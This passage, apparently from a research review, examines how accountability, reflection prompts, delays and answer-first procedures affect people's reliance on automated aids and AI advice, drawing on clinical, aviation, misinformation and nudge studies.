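Patients were better off without the unnecessary antibiotics, whatever the doctors' motives. But the motives matter to anyone who wants to require written reasons elsewhere, because concern for reputation improves decisions only when the people who may read the reasons approve of good decisions.

Several details suggest that reputation did much of the work. Everyone in the trial had learned the guidelines, so ignorance can't have been the main problem. The prompt threatened doctors with an embarrassing sentence in the record, and they could escape it by cancelling the prescription, with no need to reconsider the case. Peer comparison involved no pause or written reasons at all, and it worked about as well while it lasted. Debra Goff, an infectious disease pharmacist whom CIDRAP quotes, put its success down to competitiveness and "public shaming".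 ("Public" overstates it, since the emails went to the doctors themselves.)

The return to old habits is harder to interpret. Doctors may have been protecting their reputations and stopped when nobody was asking for reasons. Or the prompt may have reminded them to think about each case, and they forgot without it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group of doctors who typed reasons that nobody else could see.

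The main outcome can't show whether judgement improved either. It counted only visits for which the guidelines recommend no antibiotics, so a doctor who stopped prescribing them to anyone would have had a perfect score. Testing a reflection prompt only on an AI's wrong outputs would have the same problem. The pilot also looked at sinusitis and sore throats, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. Prescribing for these fell only from 50.3% to 44.7%, and no intervention affected it significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but the pilot was too small to rule out that some patients went without antibiotics they needed.

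In other settings, the audience may not favour the right answer. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over information that was objectively more accurate. In the antibiotics trial, guidelines had already established the right decision, and colleagues could be expected to agree with it. Someone who reviews an AI's output usually has no such guideline for the case at hand, because a case with one would have little need for a reviewer.

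### Accountability and automated aids

In the 1990s, psychologists began to study accountability in people who work with machines, because pilots were relying on increasingly automated cockpits. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. In a commission error, which is a form of overreliance, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

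*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how often people using an automated aid missed events or followed wrong instructions in a simulated flying task. The 80 students who took part had to steer, watch gauges and report their position, and half of them had an aid that told them when to act. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their other instruments were always right. On six occasions, the aid failed to report an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Over the whole task, students with the aid still responded correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 84% for those without it, because the aid was usually right.

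*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer such errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The task suited accountability well because the correct information was on the screen, the students knew how to read it, and the errors came largely from failing to look or from trusting the aid too much. Reviewers of AI outputs are in a similar position when they have a reliable source next to the output, such as the document that an AI has summarised, but in a much worse one when they would have to know more than the AI to see the mistake.

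The results for professional pilots are less clear. *Automation bias*, a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. The instruction may have added little because pilots already answer for their decisions every day. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable causes checking.

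Later research has done little to show how far these findings extend. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, notes that most studies of accountability looked at people dealing with other people, and that it is unclear whether their results apply to people working with automation. A new problem is that it can become unclear who is responsible. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) argues that teachers may feel less answerable when they can say a suggestion came from the model, or when school policy doesn't specify who should check it.

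### When only disagreement needs a reason

Many systems prompt people for a reason only if they override the machine. Hospital software, for example, often lets a doctor follow a drug warning with one click but prompts for an explanation if the doctor wants to ignore it. This makes agreeing with the machine easier than overriding it, though the design seems natural, since a manager would want to look into departures from the default.

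A simple model shows how this affects decisions. Suppose a reviewer thinks that an AI output is wrong with probability p. Accepting a wrong output costs the reviewer A, changing a right one costs B, and writing a reason for an override costs k. A reviewer who wants to keep these costs low overrides the AI when

p > (B + k) / (A + B)

If A and B are both 10 and no reason is required, the reviewer overrides any output that is more likely to be wrong than right. If the effort of writing a reason takes 2 off the value of overriding, the reviewer overrides only when at least 60% sure the output is wrong, and accepts one that is 55% likely to be wrong. Fewer overrides mean more overreliance and less underreliance. This could be an improvement where reviewers often override correct outputs, but it's a strange feature for a system meant to catch the AI's errors.

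The antibiotics prompt had the same asymmetry, since only doctors who went ahead with the prescription had to explain themselves. This helped because cancelling was almost always right. When nobody can identify an AI's errors in advance, people have to justify correct overrides as well as wrong ones.

A box for override reasons also fits badly with the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock identified. An employer who has bought an AI system presumably expects it to be useful, so employees can guess which answer will cause less trouble. The box also appears after they have decided. The timing matters less once employees have learned to expect the box, but they then also expect to have to defend their decision only if they disagree with the AI.

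Asking reviewers for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI would remove the asymmetry, but they would have to write a great deal about outputs that are fine, and they may start typing stock reasons. An alternative that requires less writing would be to tell reviewers in advance that someone will ask them to explain a few randomly chosen decisions, including ones where they agreed with the AI. This follows from the theory, but it would need testing.

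The law may create a similar asymmetry without any box to fill in. In November 2026, Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported for Axios that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with an AI. The figures come from an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in May 2025. According to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells radiology software, 1,334 US adults took part. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. These are the results for the brain bleed, with the figures for the first and last rows from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025):

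| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, but half of its alarms are false | 49% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, with its rate of missed cases given | about a third |

When the AI disagreed with the radiologist, the radiologist's risk of losing the case was about 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer, and 63.5% did when it hadn't. In the brain bleed case, telling jurors about the AI's false alarms removed the added risk. That makes sense, because ignoring an alarm looks less negligent if half of such alarms are wrong.

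All of these radiologists had made a mistake, and the AI's alarm was right. Radiologists don't get sued for correctly ignoring a false alarm, so good overrides earn them no legal credit to offset the penalty for bad ones. In the model, this raises B for a doctor considering dismissing an alarm. Going along with a false alarm does the doctor little harm, since it typically leads to another scan, and the patient bears the anxiety and much of the expense. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that this gives radiologists an incentive to go along with the AI, since the consequences are too severe if they contradict it and turn out to be wrong. The incentive is mostly to obey alarms, because a radiologist who sees something suspicious on a scan that the AI has cleared can order a follow-up with little legal risk.

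The mock jurors read only a short description, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates, and the experiment didn't test whether doctors change their behaviour. Still, an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults points in the same direction. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, the researchers concluded that doctors who follow an AI's advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. But people who follow an AI can't necessarily pass all of the blame on to it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when someone had followed an adviser's advice, people held the adviser slightly less responsible if it was an AI than if it was human. The American Medical Association has asked for laws to shield doctors from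 liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim.

Jurors were also influenced by what the radiologist did before disagreeing with the AI. In a later study by the same team, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after looking at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The second radiologist had both looked twice and formed an independent opinion, so the study can't show which of these influenced the jurors. Hospitals now have a legal reason to make radiologists commit to an answer before they see the AI's, whether or not this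 helps them catch its mistakes.

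## Pause-and-reconsider prompts online, and how large nudge effects are

The antibiotics trial tested its prompts on 248 clinicians, whereas a social media company can test a prompt on hundreds of thousands of people within weeks and so detect much smaller effects. But most experiments on social media prompts measure what people post, or say they would post, and people can share fewer false stories without getting any better at recognising them.

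### Reminders about accuracy

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed about 1,000 Americans 36 political headlines, half of them false. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and another said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group was only 6 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. One false headline was about the arrest of more than 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans in the first group rated it as accurate, but 51% of those in the second would consider sharing it.

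Pennycook and colleagues think people share false headlines mainly through inattention. People care about accuracy, but on social media they are thinking about other things, such as what their followers will like. To test this, the researchers had some people begin a survey by rating the accuracy of one non-political headline, supposedly to help with another study. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share 24 other headlines. In the first two experiments, with 727 and 780 people, the accuracy reminder lowered willingness to share false headlines by nearly 6% of the length of the scale, without changing willingness to share true ones.

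They also tried the reminder on Twitter, with 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers consider very untrustworthy. They sent each user a private message asking how accurate they thought one headline was. They chose the date of each message at random and compared users who had received it with users who hadn't yet. They scored news sites from 0 to 1 using fact-checkers' ratings; Infowars scored 0.02, Fox News 0.39 and the New York Times 0.93. In the 24 hours after the message, the average score of the sites that users linked to rose by 0.007 from a baseline of 0.34, a gain of about 2%, or about 5% excluding days when the user wouldn't have posted anyway. Many users probably never read the message, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted beyond a day.

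The best estimate of the effect in surveys comes from Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*. They pooled all 20 experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Accuracy prompts lowered average willingness to share false headlines from 34.1 to 30.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, a fall of about 10%. Willingness to share true headlines rose from 39.6 to 40.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Pennycook and Rand also report a 72% increase in "sharing discernment", the gap between true and false headlines. The percentage is large because the gap was small at first, growing from 5.5 points to 9.5. The effect lasted for the 20 to 30 headlines of a session and was slightly stronger for the first four.

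Pennycook and Rand included their unpublished experiments, so they can't have left out failures, but all the experiments came from one group. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) independently repeated one of Pennycook and Rand's earlier experiments, on headlines about COVID-19. With 701 people they found no effect. After adding 882 more they found a small one (p = 0.017), but this p-value isn't corrected for testing the data twice, which makes a false positive more likely. The effect is probably real, but small and easy to miss.

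### Explaining how one knows

Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tried a more demanding prompt on 501 Americans recruited online. About half saw the request "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false" before rating how likely they would be to share each headline. The rest only gave the rating. On a scale from 1 to 6, explaining lowered the average rating for false headlines from 2.11 to 1.79 (d = 0.27) and made no difference for true ones. Of the people who only gave ratings, 57% said they were likely to share at least one false headline, compared with 39% of those who also explained.

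Participants had seen half of the headlines earlier in the session, and the effect for those was about half as large (0.18, compared with 0.35 for new ones). Fazio suggests that a headline seems truer the second time, so people find less reason to doubt it. The experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts once the prompt is gone, because people in the explanation group had to explain every headline.

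Fazio's study also can't show which part of the task helped. Writing an explanation might lead people to consult what they already know, slow them down, or remind them that accuracy matters. The study had no comparison group that simply waited for the same amount of time.

The wording of such a prompt may matter a great deal. Handley-Miner and Young (2024), in *Does the process of explaining affect one's beliefs?*, asked people to explain the phenomena reported in scientific headlines. Across three studies with a total of 476 participants, people thought a claim more likely to be true after trying to explain it, and believed it more than people who had written down any thoughts they had, retyped the headline or simply read it. Fazio's question leaves open whether the headline is true, whereas someone who explains why a phenomenon occurs has to start by supposing that it does. Asking reviewers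 to explain why an AI's answer is right might similarly make them more confident in wrong answers.

### Reconsidering an offensive reply

In May 2021, Twitter began prompting users who were about to post a reply that its software classified as offensive. According to MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021), the prompt read "Want to review this before Tweeting?" and let people send, edit or delete the reply. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a six-week trial that Twitter ran just before the launch. Twitter paid for the research and employed all three authors at the time.

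The trial included 219,052 people who had written an offensive reply. A random half saw the prompt whenever they wrote one, up to twice a day. They posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. The total number of replies did not fall.

Most prompts had no immediate effect. People sent 69% of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged 37 less offensive, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. Some people had only put an asterisk in a swear word. Overall, about 17% of prompts led to a milder reply or none at all. Twitter had announced after earlier tests that 34% of people revised or withdrew their reply, but that figure counts every edit, including those that only added an asterisk.

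The prompt seems to have changed later behaviour too. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. But people became more likely to send a reply unchanged as they saw more prompts, and Katsaros and colleagues did not follow users after the trial.

Twitter's prompt also gave people information, which a blank delay doesn't. It appeared only when the software had flagged a reply, and human raters labelled 95% of a sample of 1,929 flagged replies as toxic. Users therefore learned that their words would probably come across as offensive, and perhaps also that Twitter was paying attention. A prompt that appears before every AI output doesn't indicate which outputs are likely to be wrong. If a company had software that could flag its AI's errors this reliably, it could correct many of them before a reviewer saw them.

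### Attention, caution or inconvenience

These prompts may work by directing people's attention to accuracy or to how others will take their words. They could also work by making people more cautious about posting anything, or by making posting a nuisance. The difference matters to designers because general caution and inconvenience would also discourage people from accepting an AI's good outputs.

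Inconvenience can't explain the results of the headline experiments. The accuracy reminder came once, at the start, so sharing a headline later took no extra effort. Fazio's participants had to write an explanation whether or not they wanted to share the headline, so declining to share saved them no effort. On a real platform, only people who wanted to share a story would have to explain it, and many might give up on sharing true stories too. Inconvenience could explain Twitter's result, since people could avoid the prompt by being more polite. The steady total number of replies doesn't rule this out, because only offensive replies triggered the prompt.

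General caution also explains the headline experiments poorly, since it should have reduced the sharing of true headlines. *I Think This News Is Accurate* found that getting people to endorse a headline's accuracy made them share less fake news and more real news, which is further evidence against general caution as the explanation.

The most direct evidence for the attention explanation comes from the third survey experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, with 1,268 people. People who first rated how funny a headline was later shared as many false headlines as people who had rated nothing. Those who first rated a headline's accuracy, or answered a question about how important it is to share only accurate news, shared fewer. The content of the prompt therefore mattered in this experiment, which made the kind of comparison Hullman's argument calls for. The Twitter experiments had no comparison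 group like the one that rated humour.

Extra time doesn't seem to be the reason either. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, limiting people's time made no detectable difference to which stories they would share. This is weak evidence because participants had already judged each story's accuracy and would share few stories anyway (7% of the false ones and 11% of the true ones).

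If accuracy prompts work through attention, they mostly get people to use a judgement they could already make. Pennycook and Rand found that the prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated least plausible, with an average correlation of 0.77 across 15 experiments. In another experiment, Pennycook and colleagues had 710 people decide whether to share headlines, either as usual or right after judging each one's accuracy. From the difference, they estimated that 51% of the sharing of false headlines comes from inattention, 33% from people who believe the headline, and 16% from people who know it is false.

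An accuracy prompt can do little for people who believe a false headline. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that a prompt only works if people can recognise to some extent that the content is false. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post argued that much disinformation appeals to the reader's wish to be rational, for example by citing a study that supposedly shows some danger and asking why nobody is talking about it. Stopping to think may not help much against this kind of disinformation.

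This limits how far the research applies to AI interfaces. People on social media have many reasons to share a story, and accuracy is easy to forget. Someone reviewing an AI's work is already supposed to check whether it is right, so a reminder that accuracy matters should add less. The reviewer's harder problem is recognizing what is false, as it was for the people who believed the headline.

A few studies measured judgement of truth. Bago, Rand and Pennycook found in *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020) that deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. According to *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, people who were led to think about accuracy when they first saw a headline were less inclined to rate it as accurate just because they had seen it before. So thinking about accuracy can improve judgement as well as behaviour, at least for headlines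 that people know enough to doubt.

### How selective publication inflates an average

The effects of these prompts look small beside the best-known estimate for nudges in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 (Cohen's d). Most of the studies reported that the nudge worked, as *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) notes. But researchers and journals tend to publish successes more readily than failures, which alone can make an average much too high.

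For example, suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.1, and 100 teams each test it honestly on 100 people, half of them in a control group. With groups this small, the estimates vary a lot by chance (the standard error is about 0.2), and a positive result is statistically significant only if it is above 0.39. About seven teams will get such a result by luck, and their estimates will average about 0.48. The other 93 will average about 0.07. If journals publish all seven significant results and one in ten of the others, the roughly 16 published studies will have an average effect of 0.25, two and a half times the true effect.

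This problem affects large studies much less. If each team had tested 10,000 people, nearly all of them would have found a significant effect close to 0.1, and it would hardly matter which results the journals chose. When publication is selective, small studies therefore report bigger effects than large ones, and low estimates are missing. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that the distribution of nudge effects is clearly cut off at the low end.

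Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, used these traces to correct the average. They combined many statistical models and gave most weight to those that best predicted the data. Some models estimate how much more readily journals publish significant results. Others use the relationship between a study's precision and its result to estimate what an extremely precise study would find. The table shows the effects before and after correction. Some studies reported several results, so the last column uses only the most precise result from each.

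| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information (such as clearer labels or what other people do) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (such as defaults or making an option easier) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (such as reminders or commitments) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. For nudges as a whole, the data in the middle column fit an average effect of zero and a positive average about equally well. The most precise results alone favour a positive average by about three to one. The evidence against an average effect is much stronger for information nudges, at more than ten to one in both columns.

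Mertens and colleagues had themselves found publication bias but judged it to be moderate, arguing that a plot of the studies' results against their precision only partly supported severe bias. They calculated that the average would be 0.31 with moderate bias and 0.08 with severe bias, so the dispute is largely about its severity. Maier and colleagues reply that the relationship between precision and results meets the usual standard for "severe". Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

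All such corrections rely on assumptions about what is missing. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that false assumptions about the extent of publication bias lead to wrong estimates, and recommends also looking at experiments that aren't subject to it. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did this in *RCTs to Scale* (2022). They obtained the complete trial records of two nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments: the US Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team.

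*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarises DellaVigna and Linos's findings on the size of nudge effects. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges increased the behaviour that the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute the difference mainly to selective publication and small samples in the academic trials.

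The nudge units' average effect is small but statistically significant, so some nudges do work. An extra 1.4 points can be worthwhile if it only takes rewording a letter the government was going to send anyway. A reflection prompt is a greater burden because it takes up some of the reviewer's time on every output.

In preregistered studies, researchers commit to a method of analysis in advance, so they have less freedom to look for a flattering result. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, cite a meta-analysis of preregistered nudge studies with an average effect of 0.23. That is about half the original estimate, with no correction for publication bias.

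### What the averages pool

We could learn little about reflection prompts from even a perfectly corrected average, because it combines such different studies. The Data Colada post "Meaningless Means" criticised the figure of 0.43 on these grounds, but stressed that Mertens and colleagues had only done what meta-analysts are told to do. Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variety of the studies is an important issue. Their original analysis had also found that effects vary widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero.

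Szaszi and Goldstein's review uses an imaginary sleeping pill to illustrate how much nudge effects vary. If the pill were like nudges, it would add 8 minutes of sleep a night on average, but it might add as much as 108 minutes or take away 92, and nobody could say in advance which. Even defaults, which are among the most reliable nudges, sometimes backfire. In one study, fewer people turned up for a colonoscopy when the clinic sent them an appointment than when they had to book one themselves.

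The three categories in the table don't separate prompts that make people think from other nudges. The largest effects are in the structure category, which includes defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a similar pattern in research on healthy eating, where making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels and other information. A designer who used the average effect of all nudges to predict the effect of a reflection prompt would be relying heavily on results from nudges that require no thought.

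Nudge studies also usually count how many people do what the designer wants. That works when the designer already knows the right choice, as with the antibiotics prompt, but not when people are reviewing AI outputs and the designer doesn't know which answer is right. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article on self-regulation, reports that how susceptible people are to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. Reviewers presumably want to be right, but this doesn't help them when they can't tell which answer is right.

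Pennycook and Rand's analysis is the closest of these syntheses to an estimate for reflection prompts, but it covers only reminders about accuracy and their effect on sharing. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, is closer to professional work, as it covers nudges that encourage clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from their treatment. Across 37 studies, the nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by about four. However, none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias, and the results varied so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from cutting the odds by almost two thirds to multiplying them by 47.

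## Waiting for the AI's answer, or answering before it

Some researchers have directly tested whether a pause helps people judge an AI's advice, since averages across all kinds of nudges can't show this. The simplest way to create a pause is to make the AI slower. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), a thesis that followed a 2019 paper, reports a series of experiments in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with an algorithm's advice. When the algorithm took longer to respond, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. If the delay had only made people suspicious, they would have followed both less. In interviews, participants often said they used the wait to think about the task and compare how they and the algorithm made their estimates.

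Park's participants had to tell a good algorithm from a bad one. More often, someone who oversees an AI has to spot the occasional mistakes of a system that is usually right, which is probably harder.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested this harder task with their photographs of meals. Participants picked an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, each from a list of about ten. On every plate, one ingredient had far more carbohydrates than the rest. The best answer was to replace it with something low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour.

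The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. On three meals out of every twelve, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient instead, so it was right 75% of the time. Each suggestion came with an explanation that estimated how much carbohydrate the replacement would cut and how similar it would taste.

Three versions of the interface included a cognitive forcing function. One had the 30-second wait, during which the researchers hoped people would form their own idea and then check the explanation against it. Another used the answer-first procedure, which the researchers hoped would make people want to know why the AI disagreed with them. The third, an on-demand version, showed the suggestion only if the person clicked a button.

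Two other versions showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. A final version had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person tried two versions.

The table shows how often people identified the main source of carbohydrates. The last row is a reconstruction from the paper's rounded averages, not a result that Buçinca and colleagues reported.

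| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right (reconstructed) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately got only 8% of meals right, compared with 49% for people without an AI. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of this drop, since so many people could find the answer unaided. Cognitive forcing reversed a little under half of the drop, raising accuracy to 27%, and cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. Both changes were statistically significant.

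The results were weaker for the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got 9% of complete decisions right with cognitive forcing and 3% without it. Overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ reliably. This fits Hullman's suspicion that interruption alone produces much of the effect, because simply making people wait did not work detectably worse than having them answer first. But only about 45 people tried each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

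Enforced delays of 10 and 20 seconds did not help people solving reasoning problems without an AI. The wait in the meal experiment may have helped because it also kept the AI's suggestion off the screen, so people who would otherwise have copied it had only the food to look at.

### The cost in good suggestions

Cognitive forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but their accuracy over all meals hardly changed (56% and 57%). The formula accuracy = (1 − e)·a + e·r shows where the gain went. Here e was 0.25 and r, for meals where the AI was wrong, rose from 0.08 to 0.27. That leaves a, for meals where it was right:

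- Suggestion shown immediately: 0.56 = 0.75·a + 0.25 × 0.08, so a is about 0.72.
- Cognitive forcing: 0.57 = 0.75·a + 0.25 × 0.27, so a is about 0.67.

In every 100 meals, people with cognitive forcing got nearly five more right among the 25 where the AI was wrong. But they got nearly four fewer right among the 75 where the AI was right, so greater underreliance cancelled most of the benefit.

The reconstruction is rough because rounding alone could put the fall in a anywhere from three to seven percentage points. The small sample also makes the averages uncertain, so a may not have fallen at all, or may have fallen by about twice as much. But if a did not fall, overall accuracy should have risen by nearly five points, and there was no sign of that in the experiment. Overall accuracy for the complete decision was slightly lower with cognitive forcing (33%, compared with 35%), though this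 difference could also be due to chance.

If these estimates of a and r are right, the forcing designs raise accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If it were wrong one time in ten, they would lower accuracy from about 66% to 63%. Many AI systems that people oversee are wrong less often than that, although people might behave differently with a more reliable AI.

Cognitive forcing made people better at choosing when to ignore the AI, rather than just making them ignore it more often, though the improvement was too small to make a clear difference to the total. Hiding the AI's suggestions on a random 46% of meals would also have raised r to 27%, but it would have lowered a to about 57%, because people often need the help. With cognitive forcing, r was the same and a was about 67%.

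They would still have done better by always following the AI, which found the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of meals.

### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues used four questions to measure their participants' need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into a high half and a low half. They concluded that cognitive forcing mostly helped the high half, and warned that it could widen the gap between people who like to think and people who don't.

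The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised correct identification of the main source of carbohydrates by similar amounts in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. The gains differed more for the complete decision, where the high half improved from 2% to 11% and the low half from 3% to 6%. Buçinca and colleagues tested each half separately, and only the high half's improvement on the complete decision was statistically significant. That doesn't establish that the two halves responded differently, for the same reason that the experiment with one-minute delays didn't establish a difference between men and women.

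The split also shows that overreliance can be a misleading measure. When the suggestion appeared immediately, people in the high half accepted 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions, while people in the low half accepted 50%. But the low half was no better at finding the right answer, because they more often picked another wrong ingredient (38% of the time, compared with 16%).

The half of participants who enjoyed thinking more liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones and trusted the AI less when using them. The other half's ratings hardly changed. Across the whole sample, the forcing designs had an average preference rating of 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the ordinary designs. This difference could be due to chance, although Communications of the ACM reports that participants disliked the forcing designs. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Giuseppe Riva,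 a psychologist quoted in the magazine, expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to accept more friction than consumers would.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, later found no sign that need for cognition affects how much doctors rely on an AI. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The doctors gave a first answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and could then move the slider. Need for cognition predicted neither how far they moved towards the AI's answer nor how much they said they trusted it. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

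This doesn't contradict Buçinca and colleagues, because every dermatologist answered first. Testing whether answering first helps some people more than others would require a group that saw the AI's answer immediately. Enjoyment of thinking may also vary less among dermatologists who volunteer for an unpaid study than among online workers.

### Committing to an answer first

Besides their legal purpose, answer-first procedures are meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one encounters. People who see the AI's answer first may adjust it only slightly, whereas people who have already formed an opinion can compare it with the AI's. But their own opinion can also become an anchor, which may lead them to reject good advice.

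*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) based its design on RisCanvi, a system that officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials see the system's assessment first, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about one in five of the prisoners it classes as high risk reoffend.

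In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI gave an assessment that fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other saw the assessment first.

In the third case, the AI's assessment was wrong. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. This large difference shows only that wrong advice does harm, because the people who judged first hadn't seen the advice yet. When they saw it and had to confirm or modify it, the share who were right fell to 43%, compared with 34% in the other group at the same step. That remaining difference could be due to chance.

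Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's wrong verdict, while 32 kept the right one. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. Committing to an answer first seems to have stopped most people from copying the AI's mistake, though many still seem to have moved partway towards it.

The second experiment, with 260 people, used nine cases with clearer testimony. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had already seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who hadn't seen it yet. So the AI's mistakes affected people's judgement even in easy cases.

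Experts in other studies had the opposite problem and hardly revised their answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven of them saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight then changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements. They changed about 5% of the judgements that had initially disagreed with the AI.

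The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. The clearest comparison comes from the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, since the right answer is most certain for those:

| | AI's results shown from the start | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

This is the same trade-off as in the meal experiment, on a smaller scale. Across all the findings, accuracy was 91% when participants saw the AI's results from the start and 90% when they made their own diagnosis first, while the AI alone scored 94%. With so few participants, the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences this small. Fogliato and colleagues also review earlier experiments on predictions about defendants, in which answering first either improved results marginally or made no difference.

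The timing of the AI's results mattered mainly for less serious findings. When the AI flagged something that wasn't critical to the animal's health, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have already been checking carefully for critical findings, so answering first would have improved little.

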